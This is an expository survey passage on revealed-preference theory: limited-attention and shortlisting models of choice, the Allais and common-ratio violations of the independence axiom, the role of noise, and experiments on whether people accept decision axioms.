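The shopper never buys x when y is in stock, and buys y when only x and y are in stock. By Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, y is better than x, but the shopper prefers x. The attention-filter inference recovers this preference. Removing y from the full stock moves the choice from z to x, so the shopper prefers z to y. Removing z as well moves the choice from x to t, so the shopper prefers x to z, and therefore x to y.

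Bernheim and Rangel had acknowledged that an analyst who knows that the agent believes it is choosing from a different set should take this into account. If we treat the first aisle as the menu, x and y never appear together and the criterion no longer ranks them. But sales records don't show who walks down which aisle, or that the shopper's attention works like a filter, so both methods depend on a fact about attention that the records don't contain. Applying the criterion to the full stock list assumes that the shopper sees everything, which is a stronger assumption than the filter.

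### Consistent choices reveal the least

Under the attention-filter model, an observer learns about an agent's preferences only when removing an unchosen option changes the agent's choice. This never happens with an agent that satisfies WARP. Such an agent may consider every option and take the best, or it may notice only the option it picks, so its choices, though perfectly consistent, fit every ranking and reveal nothing about its preferences.

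Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, reanalysed an experiment by Inoue and Shirai in which 45 pairwise comparisons were possible. Under the attention-filter model, they could recover no preferences for 63 percent of the subjects, and they recovered an average of about one comparison per subject.

To fix this, they assume that the agent always notices at least two options, so it makes at least one comparison before choosing. Suppose it picks x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. These choices are consistent, so under the original model they reveal nothing about its preferences. With the extra assumption, the agent prefers x to z and y to w. It also prefers x to at least one of y and w. Since it prefers y to w, it must prefer x to w in either case, so x is its best or second-best option. In the experimental data, this assumption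 raised the average to nine comparisons per person, about a third of what full attention would reveal.

The assumption does rule out some behaviour. If an agent notices both options in every pair, its choices from pairs directly reveal its preferences. Those choices then can't form a cycle, so the agent in the first table no longer fits the model. But in the experiment, Freer and Nosratabadi found that fewer than 1 percent of the subjects who fitted the original model failed the stricter one.

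Other researchers assume that attention varies from one occasion to the next, and look at how often the agent picks each option. *A Random Attention Model* (Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) assumes that removing an option never makes the agent less likely to have any particular consideration set that excludes it. Suppose the agent picks a more often when b is on the menu than when it isn't. Consideration sets without b can't explain the difference, because removing b makes none of them less likely. So the agent must sometimes have noticed b and picked a anyway, which means it prefers a to b. If removing an option never makes the agent pick another one less often, this model also reveals nothing about the agent's preferences.

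Assuming a specific mechanism of attention lets us infer more from the data, but the inferences can be badly wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues describe an online customer who ranks c over a over b and searches on several devices, which show different numbers of results. The customer picks a 50 percent of the time from {a, b, c} but only 15 percent of the time from {a, c}, where c is displayed more prominently. The well-known logit attention model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits all the customer's choice frequencies exactly, yet it yields a unique ranking, a over b over c, that puts the customer's favourite last. Under the weaker assumption, the data reveal only that the customer prefers a to b, which is true.

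Under a different assumption about attention, the same reversal can reveal a different comparison. In *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the agent notices an option at least as often on a small menu as on a larger menu made by adding options to it. Suppose the agent picks a more often from a large menu than from the pair {a, c}. If it preferred a to c, it would pick a from the pair every time it noticed a, which is at least as often as it notices a on the large menu. So it must prefer c to a. This is also true of the online customer, and the two assumptions together recover the whole ranking.

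The agent in the first table shows the same difference without any randomness. When removing y moves its choice from x to z, an observer who makes the attention-filter assumption infers that it prefers x to y. An observer who instead makes the overload assumption, that whatever the agent notices on a large menu it also notices on a smaller one, infers that it prefers z to x. If both assumptions hold, the ranking must be z over x over y. The choices don't determine which assumption is right, because both interiors in the table satisfy the attention-filter assumption but only the one that ranks z first satisfies the overload assumption.

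Information beyond the choices themselves can help identify what people considered. Cheung and colleagues assume that the observer knows how often a shop displays each advertisement. If the shop often advertises a product that customers would buy if they considered it, but they rarely buy it, then the advertisement can't often be making them consider it. This puts an upper limit on the advertisement's effect on attention. Showing that it has any effect requires a further assumption about how attention works without it. Researchers can also track people's eyes to see what they look at.

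In market data, researchers look for inattention in how demand responds to prices and other product attributes. Under full attention and some further conditions, these responses are symmetric between products, so Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use departures from symmetry to detect inattention. However, *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows that asymmetry can also arise under full attention if buyers' choices depend on how much money they have left. Without such income effects, symmetry is also compatible with limited attention as long as the consideration sets are stable.

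### Shortlisting

An agent can also reverse its choices while noticing every option. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone choosing a resort who first rules out any hotel with fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, and then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, call this kind of procedure a *rational shortlist method*. The agent applies two relations, always in the same order. It uses the first to eliminate every option that another option on the menu beats, and the second to choose from what is left.

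One of Manzini and Mariotti's examples is a commuter with three routes to work, x, y and z. Route z is the shortest and y the longest. Route y has less traffic than z, but the commuter finds the other traffic comparisons hard to make. The commuter considers traffic first and then length. When all three routes are open, the commuter rules out z because y has less traffic, then takes x because it is shorter than y. When only two routes are open, the commuter takes x over y because of the length, y over z because of the traffic, and z over x because of the length.

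These are the choices in the first table, so that agent may not be inattentive. Such cycles are common. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64 percent of the subjects produced at least one cycle among three options.

Rubinstein and Salant characterise shortlisting by a single axiom, *exclusion consistency*. Suppose that an agent picks a from some menu and that adding b makes it pick a third option. The axiom requires that the agent never pick a from any menu that contains b. A shortlister satisfies it because the arrival of b can have this effect only if b eliminates a. Manzini and Mariotti use two axioms instead:

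- if the agent picks an option from each of two menus, it also picks that option from the two menus combined;
- if the agent picks x both from {x, y} and from a larger menu that contains y, it doesn't pick y from any menu in between.

Both papers show how to recover the two relations from a complete set of choices. Rubinstein and Salant count b as eliminating a whenever adding b makes the agent switch from a to a third option, and they infer the second relation from choices between two options. For the commuter, adding y to {x, z} moves the choice from z to x, so y eliminates z. Manzini and Mariotti count b as eliminating a whenever the agent never picks a with b on the menu. By their rule, x also eliminates y.

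Both answers reproduce every choice, so the choices don't show whether x beats y on traffic or on length. They also don't show how the commuter's second relation ranks y and z. The actual second relation, length, ranks z above y, but both recovery methods rank y above z because the commuter picks y from that pair. This difference doesn't affect any choice, since y always eliminates z before length is considered. It would matter for predicting which route the commuter would take if traffic were no longer a problem.

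### Telling the two processes apart

Some patterns do separate the models. In the *attraction effect*, which marketing researchers have documented many times, adding an inferior "decoy" changes the choice between two other options. The agent picks x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, d}, where d is a worse version of y. It also picks y from {y, d} and x from {x, d}.

Limited attention can produce this if the agent likes y best but notices it only when d is there too. Shortlisting can't produce it, because adding d to {x, y} moves the choice from x to y, so d would have to eliminate x, yet the agent picks x from {x, d}. Masatlioglu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teppan and Felfernig in which adding a decoy for each option led people to choose as if there were no decoys. That pattern fits limited attention but again violates exclusion consistency.

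This is evidence against shortlisting, but it doesn't establish limited attention. As Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge, people may instead choose y because it is clearly better than the decoy.

The opposite case takes more options. Suppose an agent's second relation ranks s over x over y over z over t, and that in the first round t eliminates y, y eliminates x, and z eliminates both x and s. Its choices include the following:

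| Menu | Choice | Option removed | New choice | Comparison under limited attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {y, z, t} | z | t | y | z over t |
| {x, y, t} | t | y | x | t over y |
| {s, y, z} | y | z | s | y over z |

The comparisons form a cycle, so no combination of a ranking and an attention filter fits these choices, but a shortlister can make them. The example depends on the first relation not being transitive, since t eliminates y and y eliminates x, but t doesn't eliminate x. Removing y therefore puts x back on the shortlist, even though y wasn't on it.

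This can't happen if the first relation is transitive, because whatever eliminates an option also eliminates everything that option would have eliminated. The shortlist then behaves like an attention filter, and if the second relation is an ordinary ranking, the agent's choices always fit limited attention. The hotel guest's first relation, more stars and a lower price, is transitive. So if the guest's more complicated rule amounts to a ranking, we can't tell from any choices among hotels whether the guest rejected the other hotels or never noticed them.

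Of the 24 choice functions on three options, 12 fit shortlisting and all 24 fit limited attention. The tests are much harder to pass when there are more options. Shortlisting also rules out the four choices from {a, b, c}, {a, c}, {a, b, d} and {b, d} that contradict limited attention. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) prove in *Bounded rationality is rare* that, for most models of this kind in the literature, the share of choice functions that a model can explain goes to zero as the number of options grows.

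### When the observer sees only some menus

That result concerns complete choice functions, which researchers rarely observe. They usually test these models on choices from a few menus, and the obvious method is wrong.

The obvious way is to look for a pair of relations, or a ranking and an attention filter, that reproduces the choices on the observed menus. For a single ranking this works, because a ranking that fits the observed menus also provides a choice from every other menu. For shortlisting it doesn't. De Clippel and Rozen (2012), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, give this example:

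| Menu | {a, b} | {a, b, d} | {a, c} | {a, c, e} | {b, c} | {b, c, f} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | a | b | c | a | b | c |

Adding d to {a, b} moves the choice from a to b, so d eliminates a in the first round, and a beats b in the second. Similarly, e eliminates c, and c beats a, while f eliminates b, and b beats c. These relations reproduce all six choices, but the agent can't use them to choose from {a, b, c}. None of the three eliminates another, since the agent has picked each of them when each of the others was available, and the second-round relation is cyclic. So the agent isn't a shortlister, although a test using only the six menus would classify it as one.

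In a later version of the work, *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) construct a similar example for limited attention. They argue that observed choices are consistent with a theory only if the theory allows some way of filling in the choices from all the missing menus, and that several earlier tests overlooked this.

Missing menus also make each reversal less informative. Suppose an agent picks a from {a, b, d, e} and b from {a, b}. If its attention follows an attention filter, it must have noticed d or e on the larger menu, so it prefers a to at least one of them, but the observer can't tell which. Seeing the choice from {a, b, d} would identify one. If the agent picks a there, it prefers a to d, and if it picks anything else, it prefers a to e.

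With many such either-or statements, the observer has to search for a ranking that satisfies all of them. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing either model is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can test every data set in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing the menus carefully. The test for limited attention is easy if, whenever the choices from two menus violate WARP, the data also include the menu of options shared by both. For shortlisting, it is enough to include every pair and every triple whose pairs produce a cycle. In the six-menu example, the missing triple is {a, b, c}, and any choice from it will refute shortlisting.

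## The Allais problem: what a violation of independence shows

The axioms discussed so far apply to options of any sort. An agent can satisfy all of them when choosing between lotteries and still not maximise expected utility, because that takes a further axiom, independence. For a lottery that gives the prizes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

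The *independence axiom* requires an agent's preference between two lotteries to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. If the agent prefers L to M, it must also prefer λL + (1 − λ)N to λM + (1 − λ)N, for any lottery N and any λ between 0 and 1, where λL + (1 − λ)N means playing L with probability λ and N otherwise. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axiom because mixing multiplies both expected utilities by λ and then adds the same amount to each.

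### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that test this axiom, one between A and B and the other between C and D. It helps to imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
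| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, and u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of the other prizes, then choosing A over B requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). Choosing D over C requires the reverse, 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The contradiction doesn't depend on how much the agent dislikes risk. On tickets 90 to 100, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the first 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D, so by independence those tickets shouldn't affect either choice.

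Allais also described a simpler test, the *common-ratio problem*. In the best-known version, people first choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first with the winning probabilities divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser takes either the safer option both times or the riskier one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that 80% of their subjects took the sure $3,000, but 65% took the riskier option in the scaled-down pair, as recounted in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026).

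The pattern is common but far from universal. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 143 experimental designs and found the usual effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. For Allais's original problem, they found the usual effect in 38 of 81 designs, no effect in 27 and the reverse effect in 16.

### Rival explanations

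The leading explanation is that people weight probabilities before combining them with utilities. An agent that does this values a chance p of winning x at w(p)u(x), where w rises from 0 to 1 but not in a straight line. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulate such an agent with u(x) = x^0.8 and

w(p) = p^σ / (p^σ + (1 − p)^σ)^(1/σ), with σ = 0.7.

For this agent, $4,000 is 1.26 times as good as $3,000. An 80% chance has only 0.68 times the weight of certainty, so the agent takes the sure $3,000. But a 20% chance has 0.87 times the weight of a 25% chance, so in the scaled-down pair the agent prefers the 20% chance of $4,000.

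If the agent weights each probability separately, splitting one prize into many nearly identical ones can inflate a lottery's value. Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, gives an extreme example: a lottery with 99 different prizes, all just over 1, where each prize has a 1% chance and there is a 1% chance of nothing. With standard estimates of w and u, the agent would value this lottery at 6.9, more than six times its largest prize.

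*Rank-dependent utility* avoids this by weighting the chance of getting at least a given prize. With the prizes ordered from best to worst, the weight on xᵢ is

w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The weights add up to 1, however finely one splits the prizes. *Cumulative prospect theory* applies the same idea separately to gains and losses from a reference point, and makes losses count for more than equal gains. In Allais's problem, the curve above adds 0.052 to the weight when a chance rises from 99% to 100%, but only 0.010 when it rises from 10% to 11%. An agent with this curve picks A and D if $5 million is between 1.06 and 1.31 times as good to it as $1 million.

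An agent that violates independence can still follow other axioms. Abdellaoui proves that replacing independence with stochastic dominance and "probability trade-off consistency" gives rank-dependent utility instead of expected utility.

Another explanation is regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In this theory, an agent compares what it gets with what the other option would have given it. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 100 gets nothing, when A would have paid $1 million. But if one draw from the table settles both lotteries in a pair, C and D differ on the same tickets and by the same amounts as A and B, so regret gives the agent no reason to prefer A to B but D to C. If separate draws settle C and D, someone who picks C has an 8.9% chance of winning nothing when D would have paid $5 million, and the prospect of that regret can lead the agent to choose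 D. Regret theory therefore predicts that the pattern depends on how the payoffs are linked, while rank-dependent utility predicts that only the probabilities matter. Regret theory also allows intransitive choices. *Risk and Rationality* (2021) likewise separates linked from independent payoffs when deriving the predictions of salience theory, in which large contrasts between payoffs attract attention.

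An observer could instead count "nothing, after turning down a sure million" as a different prize from plain nothing. The choices then no longer violate independence, just as relabelling the steak removed the diner's violation of IIA.

A third possibility is that people simply like certainty. This predicts ordinary expected-utility behaviour whenever no option is certain. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found something close to this in choices between earlier and later payments. Expected utility with discounting did well when payments were risky, but the common-ratio predictions failed sharply once the experimenters added guaranteed payments. They argue that prospect theory can't explain this pattern.

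But in simple common-ratio choices, a liking for certainty is hard to tell apart from probability weighting. If we halve the original probabilities to 50% and 40%, neither option is certain, so a liking for certainty predicts the same choice as at 25% and 20%. The weighting curve predicts nearly the same, because the riskier option's relative weight is 0.86 in one case and 0.87 in the other. Long shots are more informative. The simulated agent prefers a 1% chance of $100 to $1 for sure, which a liking for certainty alone would never produce.

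### How noise can imitate a violation

The pattern may also come from an agent whose underlying preferences satisfy independence. Suppose the agent makes logit choices with a noise scale of 1, and the sure $3,000 has an expected utility one unit higher than the 80% chance of $4,000. The agent takes the sure option with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. Dividing both winning probabilities by four shrinks the gap to 0.25, so the agent takes the safer option only 56% of the time.

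If the errors are independent, the agent makes the common-ratio pair of choices 32% of the time and the opposite pair 15% of the time. An observer who assumes that noise is equally likely to produce either reversal will conclude that the agent systematically violates the independence axiom.

This explanation also predicts that the effect reverses when the riskier option is better by one unit: the agent takes the safer option 27% of the time in the original pair and 44% in the scaled-down pair. Logit noise can't explain Allais's original problem, because the gap in expected utility between A and B is 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5), the same as the gap between C and D, so the agent would choose A as often as C.

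Logit noise also can't make a single agent favour the safer option in one pair and the riskier one in the other, but a mixed population can show this pattern. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that we can therefore infer little from choice frequencies without strong assumptions about noise. Suppose two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs, but always choose it in the original pair and choose at random in the scaled-down pair. The rest prefer the riskier option in both pairs and always choose it. The safer option then gets two thirds of the choices in the original pair and one third in the scaled-down pair, although everyone's preferences satisfy independence.

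In their appendix, McGranaghan and colleagues calculate how much errors can reduce support for the safer option. If each person picks the preferred option at least half the time, support can fall by up to 50 percentage points. Kahneman and Tversky's fall from 80 to 35 percent is within that limit. If everyone also makes more errors in the scaled-down pair, as logit noise implies, support can't fall below half its original level, or 40 percent in this case. Kahneman and Tversky's 35 percent is slightly below that, before allowing for sampling error.

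Echenique and Tserenjigmid question whether logit noise belongs in a model of expected utility, because it adds a separate error to each lottery, so the agent's ranking of lotteries at any moment almost always violates independence. They prefer a model in which the utilities of the prizes fluctuate and the agent maximises expected utility at every moment. Dividing all the winning probabilities by four then doesn't change how often the agent chooses each option, because the same lottery still has the higher expected utility at each moment. Even a modest fall in how often the agent chooses the safer option therefore counts against expected utility in this model. So whether the same choice frequencies refute independence depends on whether the noise affects the utilities of the prizes or the values of whole lotteries, and the frequencies alone don't show which.

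### Valuations instead of choices

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to get around the problem by asking people to state values. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they asked what sure amount was as good as a chance p of winning $30. They then multiplied both winning probabilities by a ratio r, asking what amount won with probability r was as good as $30 won with probability pr. Under expected utility, the two true answers are equal. Someone with a genuine common-ratio preference gives a higher answer the second time, because they prefer some amounts to the gamble when the amount is certain, but prefer the gamble when both probabilities are scaled down.

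Noise matters less here because errors of a few dollars can go either way and may cancel on average, instead of pushing choices towards 50–50. Each participant faced one ratio (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and five values of p from 0.1 to 0.9. In another set of questions, the experimenters fixed the smaller prize and asked for the larger one.

Participants showed no systematic common-ratio preference. Their average answer fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It rose from $19.54 to $20.55 for p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, which is close to the classic problem, and fell from $23.05 to $21.01 for p = 0.9 and r = 0.6. Prospect theory, fitted to the same participants' first answers, predicted rises of $3.15 to $8.63. Across both sets of questions, sign tests at the 5 percent level favoured the usual effect in 5 of 30 cases and the reverse in 11.

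The same people's choices were sometimes much stronger evidence against independence. When 65 of them chose between $22 for sure and a 90% chance of $30, 54 percent took the sure amount. When both probabilities were divided by five, only 26 percent took the $22 option, although the group's average valuations had moved slightly in the opposite direction. For a single agent with logit noise, the second figure would have been about 51 percent. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't fit expected utility with the same independent noise added to every lottery. Such noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, and people may value lotteries by a different process from the one they use to choose between them. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* (Schneider and Shor, 2016) also found that responses differed systematically between choosing, pricing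 and rating how happy an option would make someone.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that valuations have biases too. If utility isn't linear in money, errors in utility don't cancel when the observer averages dollar amounts. This is true, but McGranaghan and colleagues show that with concave utility and equal noise on every lottery, the bias favours finding a common-ratio preference. In that case, it can't explain why they didn't find one. It could if the first valuation were sufficiently noisier than the second.

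Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test, which counts a violation only if the majority choice flips between the pairs. Logit noise can't produce such a flip in a single agent. By this test, 41 percent of the 143 earlier designs show the common-ratio effect and 7 percent show the reverse, compared with 10 percent each in McGranaghan and colleagues' experiment. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also simulated 10,000 experiments on an agent that follows prospect theory rather than expected utility. A more permissive test, which allows for every mixture of noisy types, rejected expected utility 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times. However, the majority test assumes that the group has broadly shared preferences, and it can fail when they differ, as in the two-thirds example.

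Repeated choices by the same person avoid that difficulty. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between the options in each of 18 pairs 11 times, and recorded how long each choice took. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. The researchers infer that a person prefers x to y if, for every length of time, the person chose x within that time in at least as many trials as they chose y. It then follows that x has the higher utility in a broad class of models where the noise averages to zero, whatever its exact distribution.

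This revealed a preference in 89 percent of cases. Among students whose preferences were revealed in both pairs, between 52 and 65 percent preferred the riskier option in the scaled-down pair of the three common-ratio problems, compared with 9 to 14 percent when the safer option was certain. Two of the three problems modelled on Allais's original also showed a significant effect (52 against 37 percent and 53 against 34 percent), but the third did not. This is good evidence that some people's violations aren't just noise, provided that response times reflect strength of preference.

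The choice of lotteries also matters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid checked a prospect-theory agent's choices across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and the agent's choice flipped in only 383. In a follow-up with 2,102 participants, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected valuations for 20 combinations of p and r. They found both of Allais's effects near the classic numbers. Elsewhere they often found a modest common-ratio effect together with a pronounced *reverse* of the effect in his original problem, and people preferred a mixture of a sure amount and a gamble to either alone. None of the leading rivals to expected utility predicts this pattern, though it appeared in only 15 percent of individual observations. About half the variation in valuations reflected differences in preferences, and the rest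 was noise.

A single model may therefore not fit everyone. Harrison and Ross (2017) conclude from earlier work and new data that people differ in how they choose under risk, and that where expected utility fails, rank-dependent models describe more of the choices than cumulative prospect theory does.

### Separating utility from probability weighting

Even without noise, choices between single-prize lotteries don't show whether an agent is cautious because of its utility function u or because of its probability weighting function w. Suppose one agent has u(x) = √x and w(p) = p, and another has u(x) = x and w(p) = p². For a chance p of winning x, the first computes p√x and the second computes p²x. Since p²x is the square of p√x, the two agents rank all single-prize lotteries the same way. For example, both value an even chance of winning 100 as much as a certain 25.

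No common-ratio problem of this kind can reveal that the second agent violates independence, but Allais's original problem can. If the top prize is $2 million instead of $5 million, the second agent picks A and D, while the first picks B and D. The two agents also value two-prize lotteries differently. In place of an even chance of 100 or 36, the first agent would accept a sure 64, and the second would accept a sure 52.

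Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, use lotteries with two prizes to measure utility without knowing w. The observer fixes a probability and two small prizes, say one half, 16 and 36, and starts from a larger prize, say 100. The steps are:

1. Find the x₁ that makes an even chance of x₁ or 16 as good as an even chance of 100 or 36.
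2. Find the x₂ that makes an even chance of x₂ or 16 as good as an even chance of x₁ or 36.
3. Continue in the same way for as many points as needed.

Each time, the improvement in the large prize exactly compensates for getting 16 instead of 36. Under rank-dependent utility,

w(½)[u(x₁) − u(100)] = [1 − w(½)][u(36) − u(16)] = w(½)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)].

The prizes keep their order, so the weights are the same in both steps and cancel. The step from 100 to x₁ therefore adds as much utility as the step from x₁ to x₂. The first agent answers 144 and then 196. Its steps are 44 and 52, so each extra unit of money is worth less to it than the one before. The second answers 160 and then 220. Its steps are both 60, so its utility function is linear. Once the observer knows u, they can work out w(p) from the sure amount that the agent finds as good as a chance p of some measured prize.

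Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method needs more questions and more complicated lotteries than the usual methods do. An error in one answer can also affect later ones, since x₁ becomes part of the next question. They tried the method on money and length of life. People were more averse to risk when the prizes were years of life, but the curvature of utility was similar, so they attribute the difference to larger departures from expected utility. An observer who had assumed expected utility would have attributed the extra risk aversion to the utility function.

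### Does the weight depend on rank?

The trade-off method remains valid under rank-dependent utility, but that theory is disputed. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested the theory by changing a prize's rank while keeping its probability fixed.

In their main experiment, a lottery paid X with probability p, 24 with probability 0.3, and 18 otherwise. They raised the 24 by 5 and found the reduction in the 18 that left the subject indifferent. They did this with X above 24 and with X between 18 and 24. When X drops below 24, 24 becomes the best prize, and its weight changes from w(p + 0.3) − w(p) to w(0.3). With p = 0.4, the weighting curve used above and linear utility, the reduction should rise from about 2.5 to 4.0. Under expected utility, it should be 5 both times.

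Bernheim and Sprenger found no evidence that the weights were even modestly sensitive to rank. Their other measurements ruled out a nearly straight weighting curve, which would have explained this. They also didn't find the violations of dominance that one would expect if people weighted each probability separately. They suggest that people weight probabilities without regard to rank but also dislike complexity, meaning that they find a lottery less attractive when it has more possible outcomes. The liking for certainty would be a special case of this dislike.

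Wakker rejects both the test and the alternative. He argues that the stakes were too small for people to think carefully about a long series of nearly identical options. The method also assumes that utility is linear over small changes, which is less safe if the experimenter makes the changes larger to hold people's interest. Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg had used changes of at least €20 in 2007. By Wakker's account, their main findings supported rank dependence, but they also found weights that changed when the ranks didn't, which rank-dependent utility can't explain.

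He also argues that subjects in the main experiment may have ignored X because it was the same in both lotteries. If so, their answers would not change with X, whatever their weighting curve. An earlier experiment with a similar design, by Wakker, Erev and Weber, found no rank dependence, but Weber and Kirsner found it after making the shared outcome less conspicuous. Bernheim and Sprenger ran a smaller second experiment in which the lotteries had no outcome in common. This objection doesn't apply there, though Wakker thinks the stakes were still too small.

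If people cross out shared outcomes, the way an experimenter displays the lotteries can determine whether their choices satisfy independence. Someone who sees Allais's lotteries in the table of tickets can cross out the first 89 tickets and face the same choice twice. The same person may pick A and D when shown only the total probability of each prize.

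## Asking people which axioms they accept

When Leonard Savage first saw Allais's lotteries, he made the pair of choices that violates independence, although his own theory of rational choice included a version of that axiom. He then persuaded himself that he had made an error and reversed one of his preferences. Allais thought the original choices were not an error. Mongin (2019) argues in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the problem as an argument about how "the rational man" would choose, not as a description of real people.

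These choices alone don't show whether a person would regret or defend them. To find out, researchers ask people which axioms they accept and let them reconsider choices that conflict with those axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) call a violation a *mistake* if the person would not have committed it knowing that it violated the axiom. In practice, they look for violations that people reverse after seeing what the axiom implies. By this definition, the same pair of choices can be a mistake for one person, such as Savage, but not for another, such as Allais.

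### Arguing for and against an axiom

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, discussed them with the executives for about half an hour, and then let them revise their earlier choices. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports that most of the choices satisfied the principles from the start or after the discussion. It also notes that later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have steered the executives, so they used written arguments instead.

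In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people who had violated independence an argument for it, and few changed their choices. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more compelling, yet most of them satisfied independence in Allais's problem. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson also compared people's choices with their ratings, using 20 written rules. People typically gave higher ratings to the rules that conflict with expected utility, but their choices often contradicted their ratings.

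Slovic and Tversky's first experiment had only 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the result by modern experimental standards. When Humphrey and Kruse showed people arguments against their earlier choices, many who had violated independence stuck with those choices.

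These studies show how people respond to an argument about a particular choice. Someone can accept the argument without wanting to follow the axiom in every choice, or reject it because the experimenter explained it badly.

### Letting an axiom choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people about axioms in general and paid them according to their answers. They presented each axiom as a rule that could make choices for a person. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves.

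If a subject's payment turned out to depend on the decision about IIA, the subject would first pick one of three lotteries, say p from {p, q, r}. If the subject had selected the rule, the rule would then determine the choice of p from {p, q}. Otherwise, the subject would make their own choice from {p, q}. The experimenters would then play out the lottery chosen from the pair and pay the subject the prize.

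Besides IIA, transitivity and independence, the experiment included three other axioms:

- *stochastic dominance*: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of beating every possible prize, choose the first;
- *branch independence*: if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with some other component doesn't change the choice;
- *consistency*: always make the same choice from the same pair.

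People might select a rule to please the experimenter or to avoid making a decision. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included a control rule for each axiom that required the opposite. The control rule for transitivity, for instance, picks c over a for anyone who has chosen a over b and b over c. They also mixed in six meaningless rules to make the pairs of opposites harder to spot.

The subjects then made 33 lottery choices designed to provoke violations. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule the subject had selected, the screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. The subject could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions could count for payment.

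On average, subjects selected the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the control rules about 10 percent of the time. But those who selected an axiom violated it in 30 percent of the relevant choices, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't select it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When subjects faced a violation of an axiom they had selected, they changed their lottery choices to fit it in 47 percent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 percent, left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent, and made some other revision in the remaining 3 percent.

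| Axiom | Selected by | Violated at least once, among those | Violations where choices changed to fit | Violations where the axiom was dropped | Violations left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| IIA | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
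| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against comparing violation rates across axioms, because they tested some axioms with more questions, or harder ones, than others. They conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes, but they don't claim that violations are mistakes in general.

The violations that people left unresolved are the hardest to interpret. One example comes from a dominance question in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix. Written as 100 numbered tickets, the two lotteries are identical except that the better one pays $9.75 instead of $9 on five tickets and $1.50 instead of $1.25 on another five. Of the subjects who had selected the dominance rule, 59 chose the worse lottery. After seeing the conflict, 20 changed their choice, 11 dropped the rule, and 27 did neither.

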